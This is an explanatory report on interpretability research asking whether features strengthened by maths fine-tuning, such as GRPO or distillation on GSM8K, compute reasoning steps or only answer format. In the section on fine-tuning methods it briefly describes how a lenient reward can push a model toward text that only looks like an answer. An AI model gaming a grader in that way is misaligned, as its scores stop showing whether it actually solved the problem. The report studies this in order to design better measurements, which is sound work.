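# Do the reasoning features of maths-trained language models belong to chain-of-thought circuits?

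## The question and the concepts it rests on

Large language models are neural networks that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers often train a model further on mathematics by showing it worked solutions or rewarding it for correct answers, and this fine-tuning usually raises its scores on maths tests. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained networks. They have tools that split a network's internal activity into features, which are recurring patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a line break, a currency or a minus sign. When they compare a model before and after maths training, some features have grown stronger and a few look new.

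It is tempting to call these reasoning features. But the same training also teaches a model what a solution looks like on the page: where a step ends, how to mark the final answer, when to write "wait". A feature that grew during training could belong to either side. Somebody who says that maths training gave a model reasoning features is really making three claims:

1. Maths training changed these features.
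2. These features cause the higher score.
3. These features belong to the computation that works out the steps.

None of them follows from the one before it. If the solutions in a training set put a dollar sign in front of every sum of money, the fine-tuned model will write more dollar signs, and a feature that responds to dollar signs will probably grow. But the score won't change if the marking program reads only the number. If a base model (the model before the fine-tuning under study) reaches the right number but puts it in the middle of a sentence, where the marking program misses it, a feature that makes the model put its answer in a box will raise the score without doing any arithmetic. Conversely, a feature may do arithmetic but contribute nothing to the gain, because the base model already had it at full strength.

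Most of the evidence comes from small open models, with roughly 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These findings may not apply to the much larger models that companies now sell.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a line break. The network uses the tokens so far to assign a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

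The network keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two kinds of components, which read from the residual stream and add their output back into it. Attention heads copy information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers transform the information already at a single position. To subtract 8 from 36, roughly speaking, heads would have to bring both numbers to the position where the model predicts the answer, and MLP layers are a natural place to combine them. After the last layer, the residual stream at the current position determines the probabilities for the next token.

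A language model has a fixed number of layers, so each token gets the same limited amount of step-by-step computation. However, the model takes its earlier output as input, so any result it has written is available to every later token. The intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer are its chain of thought.

### GSM8K and its format

Most of the experiments measure mathematical ability with GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), after paying people to write about 8,500 problems with solutions. Each problem takes two to eight steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every one. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 7,473 training problems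 and 1,319 test problems. The writers explained their work in ordinary sentences and in their own style, which makes the solutions useful as examples of a chain of thought.

Those solutions use two kinds of notation. The first is the calculator annotation, which repeats a calculation between double angle brackets, as in <<48/2=24>>. Cobbe and colleagues added these annotations after people had written the solutions, using hard-coded rules and a fine-tuned model, and the procedure skips some lines. The annotations were ordinary tokens during training, but during testing a calculator program overwrote whatever the model had put after the equals sign. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) describes the syntax as non-standard but easy to parse, and removing it leaves plain English. The second kind of notation is the answer marker "####", which comes before the final number on the last line, according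 to OpenAI's description of the data files.

A model that trains on these files therefore learns a format along with the arithmetic. Nothing in the training objective separates the two.

Strong models have little left to gain on GSM8K. The model card for Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro* (2026) gives 99.6% for the base version, which has about a trillion parameters, and between 83% and 93% for four other large base models, with eight worked examples in the prompt. The remaining 0.4% is smaller than the 1.7% of problems that Cobbe and colleagues estimated contain errors or ambiguities. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score near the ceiling and statistics can no longer separate them. GSM8K is close to that point for the strongest models, and some much smaller models also score highly. Verma (2026), in *Inference for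 Reasoning Models*, measured 93.2% for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. GSM8K is now mainly used to study smaller or less heavily trained models, which still have room to improve and whose internals a university group has the resources to analyse.

### A worked problem

Suppose a teacher buys 3 packs of 12 pencils and gives 8 pencils away. How many are left? A solution in the style of GSM8K would be:

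```
The teacher has 3*12 = <<3*12=36>>36 pencils.
After giving 8 away she has 36-8 = <<36-8=28>>28 pencils.
#### 28
```

| Tokens | What they carry |
|---|---|
| the first 36 and the first 28 | computed content: neither number is in the problem |
| later copies of 36 and 28, including the 28 after "####" | a computed result, carried forward |
| 3, 12 and 8 | numbers copied from the problem |
| * and - | the choice of operation |
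| <<, >>, line breaks, "####" | layout |
| "The teacher has", "pencils" | wording |

Only two results in the solution are new. Everything else is copying, wording or layout, except for the operators, which are hard to classify. Choosing to subtract the 8 rather than add it is most of what there is to understand in this problem, but an operator such as a multiplication sign also looks like punctuation and is common to every maths text. The classification matters because a study of reinforcement learning described below groups features for arithmetic operators with features for line breaks, as scaffolding.

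Knowing where a feature fires is not enough to tell what it does. A feature that fires on the equals sign might represent the value 36, or it might only make a number likely to come next. A list of the tokens it fires on would look the same in either case.

### Three ways to fine-tune

In fine-tuning by imitation, the developer adjusts the model to make each token of a written solution more probable, given the tokens before it. Training gives the "####" in the pencil solution the same weight as the 36.

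Distillation trains a model to imitate solutions written by a stronger model. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied a typical distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Its developers started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had already been trained on maths, and fine-tuned it on the output of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. When a distilled model like this is compared with its "base model", the base model can therefore already do some maths.

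Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, needs no written solutions, only a way to score answers. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The algorithm then computes how far that reward lies above or below the group's average:

```
advantage of answer i = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group
```

The update makes every token of an above-average answer more probable and every token of a below-average answer less probable, within limits on how much one update can change the model. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group.

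The reward usually includes the format. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide also by Verma, advises scoring a GSM8K answer only if it is in the agreed box, because a reward that searches the text for a plausible number encourages the model to produce text that only looks like an answer. This is sensible, but suppose the model writes eight answers to the pencil problem, all eight reach 28, and only two put it in the box. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the two boxed answers get an advantage of about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. The box is the only systematic difference between the rewarded answers and the others, since the arithmetic was the same in all eight.

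### Features and sparse autoencoders

A single number in the residual stream tends to respond to many unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit for explanation. Researchers instead look for directions, which are combinations of these numbers, that each respond to one thing. In this report, a feature is a direction that a dictionary method has isolated and that responds to a recognisable pattern.

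The usual dictionary method is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on recorded activations of the model. It has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list z of feature strengths, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild x from that list:

```
z = ReLU(E·x + b)
x̂ = D·z + c
```

ReLU sets negative values to zero. E, D, b and c are the numbers that training adjusts, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. The list z is much longer than x, so the dictionary has far more features than the residual stream has dimensions. Training minimises

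```
‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(sum of the strengths in z)
```

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which measures how much the rebuilt activation differs from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most strengths to zero so that a few features account for each activation. Cheng and colleagues point out that the penalty also distorts the measured strength of the features that stay active by shrinking it. The Top-K variant drops the penalty, keeps only the K largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

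Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, trained a Top-K autoencoder on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model whose residual stream has 1,536 numbers per position. The autoencoder has 12,288 features, up to 32 of which can be active at once. It leaves a little over half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so a search through its features will miss whatever the model does in that half.

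The dictionary supplies directions without names, so researchers read the passages where a feature fires most strongly and choose a name based on them. A label such as "start of a new step" is therefore a summary of correlations. A candidate reasoning feature is one that a selection method has linked to reasoning but nobody has yet tested. A format feature tracks or produces layout, markers or stock phrases, regardless of the problem's subject.

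### Circuits and interventions

A circuit is a connected set of model parts (attention heads, MLP layers or features) that causally produces a given behaviour. Researchers have three main ways of interfering with a running model to find a circuit or test whether a feature belongs to one.

In activation patching, an experimenter copies internal activations from one run of the model into another, then checks whether the output shifts towards the first run's answer. For instance, the first run might use the pencil problem with 12 pencils per pack, and the second the same problem with 10.

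Ablation removes a component or feature during a run, often by setting it to zero. The experimenter measures what the model can no longer do.

Steering multiplies a feature's direction by a chosen strength and adds the result to the residual stream. The experimenter then measures what the model does more of or does better.

These are different kinds of evidence, and a feature can pass one test and fail another.

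### Strict and lenient accuracy

What counts as a gain depends on how the experimenter marks the answers. Strict accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and in the required format. Lenient accuracy is the share that are correct in any format. Du and colleagues add a third measure, the tag-rate, which is the share of answers that carry the required wrapper, right or wrong. If getting the answer right and writing the wrapper are independent, strict accuracy should equal lenient accuracy times the tag-rate. In their data, strict accuracy is within 2.5 percentage points of that product. This agreement is less impressive for the base model, whose strict accuracy was only 5%, twice the predicted value.

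A model's score can depend heavily on how strictly its answers are marked. *zip2zip++* (2026), a paper about compressing tokens, reports that an unmodified Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, gets 37% on GSM8K under strict marking and 75% under lenient marking.

Both rules can fail, and *vSkipper* (2026), a paper on faster model serving, gives an example of each from a widely used marking program. The strict rule rejects "#### $21" because of the dollar sign. The flexible rule takes the last number in the text, and one of the models often added a line such as "Confidence: 95%", so the program marked 95 as its answer. A still looser rule in Verma's tests often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Lenient accuracy is a better guide to whether the model found the answer, but only if someone has checked what the rule extracts.

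The two measures show that the three claims do not always hold together in at least one model. Du and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO, using a reward that required the wrapper. The features that grew most fire on operators, step boundaries and the delimiters around formulas. Steering the base model with these features reproduced the gain in strict accuracy but changed lenient accuracy much less. A different set of features mattered for the arithmetic. Ablating them lowered lenient accuracy, but adding them to the base model reproduced only a small part of the gain from training. Features may not usually divide this cleanly. When Cheng and colleagues suppressed the most active features in their distilled model's reasoning, its formulas and boxed answers deteriorated as well, which suggests that some features contribute to both content and layout.

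### Two meanings of "chain-of-thought circuit"

The phrase "chain-of-thought circuit" could refer to the parts of the model that compute the content of the steps, for example by turning 3 and 12 into 36, keeping the 36 available and turning it into 28. It could also refer to the parts that make the model write steps at all instead of answering "28" straight away.

There is good evidence that something of the latter sort exists. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that steered a single feature in LLaMA-3.3-70B, only while the model was producing its first token. The model was at least as accurate as with ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, and its written reasoning was much shorter. Steering added little when the prompt already asked for steps. The researchers conclude that the feature triggers a mode of working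 rather than refining reasoning already under way.

From here on, "chain-of-thought circuit" means a circuit that computes the content of the written steps or carries their results forward to the answer. The term excludes a switch that only starts the writing. That switch still matters a great deal, because writing steps improves answers. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give the final answer directly, its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that putting eight worked examples with steps into the prompt more than doubled the GSM8K accuracy of the largest GPT and PaLM models. Smaller models of that time gained nothing and wrote fluent but illogical steps. Today's small models do better partly because developers have trained them on step-by-step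 solutions.

Wei and colleagues also tested why steps help. In one variant, the model wrote a row of dots before its answer, one for each character in the equation it needed. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Both did about as well as using no steps, so neither extra tokens nor recalling relevant knowledge was enough to produce the benefit. The dots are a weak test, though, because nobody had trained those models to use them. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026), a position paper, argues more broadly that experiments on chain of thought tend to change the visible text, the hidden states and the amount of computation all at once. It recommends making the hidden states the object of study and not assuming that the written steps describe them faithfully.

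This makes lenient accuracy harder to use as a test. A feature that only makes a model write out its steps can raise both lenient and strict accuracy without computing any numbers. If a steered model gets more answers right, the improvement may come from the switch to writing out steps, whichever marking rule is used.

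## Circuits behind chain of thought, and how training changes them

Knowing what a chain-of-thought circuit looks like helps us judge whether a feature belongs to one. Researchers can explain fairly well how a model completes "226 - 68 =". They know less about how it carries a result from one written step to the next or picks the next step, and least about how fine-tuning changes these processes.

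### How researchers find a circuit

The search starts with two prompts. The clean prompt produces the behaviour being studied, and the corrupted prompt is nearly the same but leads to a different output. For the pencil problem, the clean prompt might end in "3*12 =" and the corrupted one in "3*10 =". Repeating activation patching for every component then shows which ones move the answer between 36 and 30.

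The choice of corrupted prompt determines what the search can find. If a component has the same activation in both runs, copying that activation changes nothing, so the component scores zero even if the model could not work without it. The search therefore finds components that handle numbers when the prompts differ only in their numbers, and components that handle layout when they differ only in layout.

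A circuit also has connections, called edges, each running from one component to a later one that reads its output. A large model has far too many edges to patch one at a time. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects at once from two ordinary runs and one backward pass, as Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, explain. The backward pass computes gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each internal value changed slightly. The most common version today adds integrated gradients (EAP-IG) and scores the edge from component u to component v like this:

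```
score(u → v) = (z_u − z′_u) · average over k = 1…m of [ ∂L / ∂(input of v) ]

each gradient is taken at the point z′ + (k/m)(z − z′)
```

Here z_u is what u writes into the residual stream in the clean run, and z′_u is what it writes in the corrupted run. L measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from those in the clean run. The score is therefore the change in u's output multiplied by the sensitivity of the final prediction to v's input, so it is 0 if u writes the same thing in both runs. If u's output differs by 1.5 along some direction and the average gradient in that direction is 0.4, the edge scores 0.6.

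EAP-IG averages gradients taken at several points between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. Wang and colleagues used five. Using only the gradient at the clean prompt would miss every edge, because L is at its minimum there and its slope is zero.

Researchers keep the highest-scoring edges and then test whether this small part of the network can do the job alone. They ablate everything else and measure how much of the original behaviour survives:

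```
faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole model − everything ablated)
```

A value of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model with every component ablated. The result depends on the kind of ablation. Zero ablation can give later layers an input that never occurred in training. Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many prompts, which disturbs the rest of the network less.

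Researchers usually compare two circuits by counting the parts they share. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) also relies on cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well the circuit for one task performs another.

### Computing a single result

Almost every step of a GSM8K solution requires some arithmetic, which is the part researchers understand best. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator, another number and an equals sign. In Llama-3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. A probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can recover the answer from about layer 16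 of 32 onwards. The circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators.

Within those MLP layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, are enough to do the arithmetic. Most respond to simple numerical patterns. One neuron fires on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and makes numbers in that range more likely. Others respond when the first number is even, or when one of the numbers is in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many neurons each have a small effect like this, and together they make 158 the most likely answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", because no neuron subtracts and nothing in the network resembles the column method that children learn.

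Ninety-one percent of the important neurons could be sorted into types of heuristic. Zeroing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems that fitted the type by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems. Each problem draws on several types at once, so accuracy did not collapse.

A search for a reasoning feature such as "the subtraction feature" may therefore find nothing in a model that subtracts well, because the parts that compute the answer look more like "result between 150 and 180".

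The heuristics also develop well before any maths fine-tuning. Among the published snapshots from Pythia's original training, the earliest with good arithmetic, at step 23,000 of 143,000, already relied mainly on heuristics. Neurons that kept their role until the end of training accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristics' total contribution at each snapshot. If other base models are similar, they can already do arithmetic before they are fine-tuned on word problems, and much of the gain from fine-tuning may come from applying that arithmetic to the right numbers.

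This experiment's findings may not apply to small Qwen models, which feature in most studies of maths fine-tuning. The models in the experiment represent a number such as 226 as one token, while Qwen models split it into digits. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that split numbers this way might work differently.

### Carrying a result to the next step

A chain-of-thought circuit also has to find the last result and combine it with the next piece of the problem. In *Iteration Head*, Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024) showed how transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer learn to do this when trained on tasks that repeat one operation. In the parity task, for example, the model reads a row of ones and zeros and writes, for each digit, whether the count of ones so far is odd (1) or even (0). For the input 1 0 1 1, it should write 1 1 0 1.

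The trained model works in three stages:

1. The first head looks back to a marker at the end of the input, which shows where the input stopped.
2. The second head uses that position and the current one to work out which input digit comes next, and fetches it.
3. The MLP layer combines this digit with the last written result, which is already at the current position because the model has just written it.

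Cabannes and colleagues call this arrangement an iteration head. The attention heads track the position in the sequence, and the MLP layer does the calculation. The researchers trained a model to copy sequences, then retrained only its second MLP layer on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy on parity with its attention heads unchanged.

The circuit cannot determine its position without the end-of-input marker, even though the marker is only layout. In this model at least, a component that responds only to a delimiter is part of the computation, which is a good reason not to dismiss every feature that fires on a line break or a "####" as formatting. However, these models learned from scratch on tasks whose steps have a fixed form. Cabannes and colleagues think large models probably develop similar circuits, but did not look for them there.

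In *How to think step-by-step*, Dutta, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied the internal workings of a full-sized model, Llama-2 7B, using logic puzzles about invented creatures so that the model could not rely on facts from its training. In one puzzle, tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses and Max is a lempus, and the model has to work out whether Max is bright. The prompt included worked examples, and the model wrote out its reasoning. Dutta and colleagues divided each solution into ten subtasks: five decisions about what to write next, three copies of a statement from the puzzle, and two inferences of the form "A is B and B is C, so A is C".

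The important heads overlapped heavily across subtasks, although the researchers had expected a separate circuit for each kind. The heads they had identified for inference worked well on all ten subtasks. The model kept more than 90% of its accuracy with only about 400 of its 1,024 heads. This result is much less specific than the arithmetic circuit, since 400 heads are too many to trace individually. The study also did not analyse the MLP layers.

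The model's behaviour changes about halfway through its 32 layers. In the first half, attention heads move information between related names, and a probe for whether two creatures were related was most accurate at around layers 10 to 15. The heads that write the answer are all at layer 16 or later.

Several attention heads write the same answer but take it from different places. Some take it from the steps the model has already written, some from the question, and others from the worked examples, where the same invented name played a different role. The inference subtasks drew on the written steps, while several of the copying and decision subtasks drew on the question. A model can therefore depend on its written steps for some tokens and not for others. This complicates the idea of a circuit that carries results forward, because the written result may be only one of several routes to the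 answer.

### Choosing the next step

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, looked for the heads that choose the next step, a job comparable to deciding to subtract in the pencil problem. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4. Their models solved logic puzzles in a compact notation, in which a step such as

```
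=> F(KB['A'], Rule4) => 'D'
```

means that rule 4 derives D from the known fact A.

They first measured how much probability each model gave to every token of a correct solution. Brackets and arrows were nearly certain. Most of the uncertain tokens, those with a probability below 0.8, occurred where the model had to choose which fact to use, whether to add another fact, or which rule to apply.

Next, Nguyen and colleagues built pairs of prompts with the same layout but a different fact or rule, which changed the correct choice. In another set of pairs, they changed the order of the search for a solution in the worked examples. They scored each head by how much its clean activation raised the probability of the right token in the corrupted run. One head in the Llama model raised the probability of the right rule by more than 30 percentage points.

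They then zeroed the highest-scoring heads, about 3% of the total. The share of correct steps fell almost to zero in all four models, although the models still wrote solutions in the right format. Zeroing a random 3% did much less damage. With the highest-scoring heads zeroed, Phi-4 did roughly as well as guessing on two established logic benchmarks, scoring 44.6% on true-or-false questions and 29.2% on questions with three options.

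This is good evidence that a model can process layout and content separately. The model lost the reasoning but kept the format, as expected if these heads belong to a circuit for content. The prompts made the separation easier to find, since every pair kept the layout fixed and the worked examples spelled out the format. The heads also aren't exclusive to logic, since zeroing all of them lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by more than random ablation did.

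The two studies' head counts do not conflict. Dutta and colleagues found that their model kept working with only about 400 heads, while Nguyen and colleagues found that theirs stopped working when it lost 3% of its heads.

### How close this comes to GSM8K

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full circuit for a GSM8K solution, from the words of the problem through each written step to the final number. The closest work is Qu and Gomes's *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026). They studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger model than most in this field, on GSM8K problems with changed names and numbers, and divided its 80 layers into four stages.

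| Stage | Ends around layer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Strip away the story | 22 | probes lose the names and objects in the problem (accuracy falls from 0.78 to 0.53, about chance) |
| Plan the operations | 36 | patching between problems that differ by one operation |
| Fill in the numbers | 40 | probes recover the problem's numbers (0.77) |
| Compute the answer | 80 | probes recover the final answer (0.93) |

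One of their experiments addresses the difference between format and reasoning. They took two versions of a problem, the second of which needed one more operation. They showed the model the second version followed by a solution to the first, so a step was missing and the model should keep working instead of writing "####". They then replaced the activation at the last token of that solution with the one from a run on the first version, where no step was missing. This produced 8% of the full effect on the probability of "####" at layer 30 and 88% at layer 36.

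The "####" marker is part of the layout, but its timing depends on whether the planned operations are complete. A feature that fires just before the marker might therefore be a format feature, or it might encode that no steps remain.

Qu and Gomes also looked for the heads responsible for planning. They added an irrelevant clause to each problem, such as a number that plays no part in the answer, and found 297 heads in layers 23 to 36 that made the model more or less likely to use it. Zeroing these heads cut accuracy from 100% to 2% on problems the model had been solving, while zeroing 297 random heads from other layers left it at 98%. Two annotators, who did not know which heads had been zeroed, then classified a sample of the failures. They agreed that 91% of the failures without the planning heads involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% in the control group.

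The type of failure is stronger evidence than the collapse itself, because removing any third of the heads in layers 23 to 36 might have done similar damage. The 297 selected heads make up about a third of the heads in those layers, and the random heads all came from other layers. The study also identifies only part of a circuit. It finds heads for one stage, but does not analyse individual MLP neurons or follow a result from one written step to the next. The probe results come from runs where the model answered directly, although some of the patching experiments included written solutions.

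Using probes to look for specialised maths heads has given mixed results. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) divided questions from GSM8K and four other datasets into 3,402 smaller questions and labelled each with the ability it required. They trained a classifier to predict the label from the heads' outputs, then suppressed the heads that the classifier relied on most. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8% of answers to retrieval questions stayed close to the original after this suppression, compared with 85% after suppressing random heads.

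The evidence for the maths heads was weaker. Suppressing them left 66% of answers close to the original in the same model, against 83% for random heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing random heads did more damage than suppressing the maths heads, and in Yi-1.5-6B the damage was equal. This may be because MLP layers do most of the calculation in the arithmetic circuit, and only a few of its heads matter. A head can also carry information about what kind of question the model is answering without helping to answer it.

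### What arithmetic fine-tuning changes

Earlier studies of circuits before and after fine-tuning mostly found that training strengthened existing circuits. Wang and colleagues point out that these studies used tasks that the base model already did well. They chose tasks it did badly: addition and subtraction, multiplication and division, number sequences, least common multiples and simple functions. Most of their reported results come from Pythia-1.4B. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy on sums with numbers up to 300 from 18% to 79%, and on sequences from 16% to 92%.

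Wang and colleagues extracted a circuit at several points during training, keeping the top 5% of edges. The circuit's components stayed mostly the same, while the edges between them changed at two to three times the rate of the components, mainly in the middle layers. This suggests that arithmetic training changes the connections between existing components more than it brings in new ones.

Some of that difference may come from the method. A component stays in the circuit as long as any of its edges does, so the edges can change while the list of components remains stable. The fixed 5% cut-off can also add or remove edges when their scores change only slightly.

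A second experiment, however, suggests that the edge changes are more than noise and show where the model needs to learn. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the model again, adding extra trainable parameters to the five layers whose edges had changed most. Accuracy on sequences reached 92%, against 82% when they added the same number of parameters to five random layers. On sums up to 300, the figures were 83% and 78%.

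Faithfulness measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, including its mistakes. The circuit for addition and subtraction had a faithfulness of 78% before training, when the model got most of those sums wrong, and the circuits for the other tasks were above 80%. A faithful circuit in a base model therefore does not show that the model could already do the task.

The models in this study had to answer without written steps, even when Wang and colleagues combined two operations, as in (61 − 45) × 45. The study shows how training can change a calculation within a single step, but not what happens to the circuits that link one step to another.

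### Heads that appear after reasoning training

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with reasoning models derived from it. These were a distilled version, a version they fine-tuned to imitate a large set of maths solutions, and versions they trained with GRPO. One GRPO run used the same large set and another used GSM8K. They extracted circuits with EAP-IG on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. An "emergent" head is one that appears in the trained model's circuit but not in the base model's.

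The base model's circuit contained 56 attention heads. Distillation added 32, imitation 34, GRPO on the large dataset 19, and GRPO on GSM8K 20. About half of the heads added during imitation had appeared by step 100, and most stayed. Under GRPO, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward fluctuated.

Park and colleagues conclude that imitation and distillation steadily build new reasoning pathways, while GRPO searches for a few useful changes and discards the rest. They also find that the new heads help with hard problems but can lead to overthinking and calculation errors on easier ones. They found no special set of heads for Qwen3-8B's "thinking" mode, whose circuits largely overlapped with those of its ordinary mode.

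The first weakness is that the clean and corrupted prompts differ in the opening words of the answer, not in the numbers or operations needed to solve the problem. For a reasoning model, the clean prompt was a problem followed by the opening words of that model's own answer, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". The corrupted prompt used the opening of a base model's answer, such as "To determine". For the base model, the openings were swapped.

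A component that works on the problem in the same way after either opening will therefore score zero and be left out of the circuit, however important it is. The circuit will probably include components that respond to the conversational tone of "Okay, so". The emergent heads may therefore partly reflect style, though the opening may also change how the model works. Prompts with the same opening and different numbers would help to separate these explanations, but the study does not report any.

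The ablations by Park and colleagues are also inconclusive. They zeroed five to ten heads at a time in the distilled models, then did the same with heads found only in the base model's circuit and with heads from a circuit for trivia questions.

| Model and heads zeroed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC (easier competition maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, none | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
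| 1.5B, emergent | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, base model | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 1.5B, trivia | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B, none | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, emergent | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, base model | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |
| 7B, trivia | 50.0 | 50.0 | 34.3 | 79.5 |

Each year's AIME has 30 problems, so the 1.5B model's fall from 30.0% to 26.6% is about one problem, and the 7B model's rise from 40.0% to 53.3% is four. A score near 40% has a standard error of roughly 9 percentage points, so neither change is strong evidence of an effect. The fall on AIME 2025 is larger, at three problems. But on AMC and GPQA, removing the base model's heads lowered the 1.5B model's scores more than removing the emergent heads did.

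The trivia heads are the most informative comparison, because removing them reduced the 1.5B model's score to zero on every test. Presumably the model needs them to write any sensible text. A large drop after zero ablation is therefore poor evidence that a head is involved in reasoning. Park and colleagues suggest that the results are mixed because some emergent heads are unimportant to the model or even harm its performance. That may be true, but it makes their claim about emergent heads harder to test, because scores can then rise or fall without counting against it.

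Park and colleagues also tried mean ablation, a gentler method, in a small trial on the 1.5B distilled model. Removing five emergent heads or five base-model heads lowered the AMC score by the same amount, from about 60 to about 50, so the method did not distinguish the two groups. They argue that a suitable average is hard to define when solutions vary so much in length and content, and use zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test. They accept that zero ablation shows only what happens when a head is completely off.

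Another result casts doubt on whether the "emergent" heads are new. Zeroing the heads that appeared during imitation training cut accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 56.0 to 0.1. The 56.0 is the base model's accuracy, so Park and colleagues seem to have removed the heads from the model before imitation training. If so, these heads were already essential, and training changed only their scores. A head counts as new even if its score only rises from just below the cut-off to just above it.

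The GSM8K run has similar problems. Scores peaked after 100 to 200 steps, with AIME up from 13.3 to about 20 and MATH from 56 to about 67, and then fell. Park and colleagues scaled the outputs of the 100-step circuit's heads in the base model. Multiplying them by 1.3 raised MATH accuracy from 56.0 to 60.2, but halving them raised it to 63.0. Both changes cut AIME from 13.3 to 3.3. Park and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between benchmarks, with some heads suited to AIME-style problems. But if these heads carried what the model had learned from GSM8K, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects. The study also does not report accuracy on GSM8K itself, so we cannot tell which heads produced any gain there.

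Park and colleagues support their account with sparse autoencoders that other researchers had already trained for Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version. They used the same kind of prompts and added up the importance scores of all the features at each layer. For each layer and type of component, they then computed the relative change:

```
change = (importance after − importance before) / (importance after + importance before)
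```

The score for how a component's importance changes runs from −1, for a component that matters only before distillation, to +1, for one that matters only afterwards. Attention in the first layer became much more important, as did the residual-stream features in the middle and later layers. MLP layers gained less. Park and colleagues take this as confirmation that distillation adds attention heads in early layers and makes the model rely more on cleanly separated representations in deep layers.

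The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both analyses use the same prompts. Attention in the first layer has access only to each token's identity and position, so it is one of the first places where a change in opening words would show up. Because the two models have different dictionaries, Park and colleagues compared totals for whole layers, not individual features or the links between them, which attribution graphs can trace. Their analysis shows where importance moved after distillation, but it does not identify any feature that computes a step.

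## What evidence would link features to reasoning

Park and colleagues showed that some heads joined a circuit after training, but not what those heads did. Features raise the same problem. The tests that researchers use on them vary widely in strength. From weakest to strongest, a researcher might show that:

1. the feature is more active during reasoning than in other text;
2. removing it lowers lenient accuracy more than removing comparable features does (necessity);
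3. adding it raises lenient accuracy (sufficiency);
4. it carries a stated share of the gain from training (mediation);
5. it receives the problem's quantities and passes on intermediate results, so that changing "36" inside the model changes the later "28" (circuit membership).

Only the last of these is direct evidence of a chain-of-thought circuit. The order is rough, because a feature can be necessary without being sufficient, and vice versa.

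### Differences in activity

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, point out that written reasoning also differs from other text in its stock words, such as "wait" and "let". A feature that only detects one of those words will separate reasoning from other text very well. Researchers can identify such a feature by inserting the words into ordinary text or by paraphrasing the reasoning.

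*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that a probe at layer 32 of a language model identified the type of reasoning a question required with 100% accuracy. But the questions for each type came from a separate dataset, so the probe could have been recognising the dataset. When the researchers used regression to remove every linear trace of the dataset, the number of answer options and the length of the response, accuracy fell to chance. They concluded that the probe had separated the types of reasoning entirely by format.

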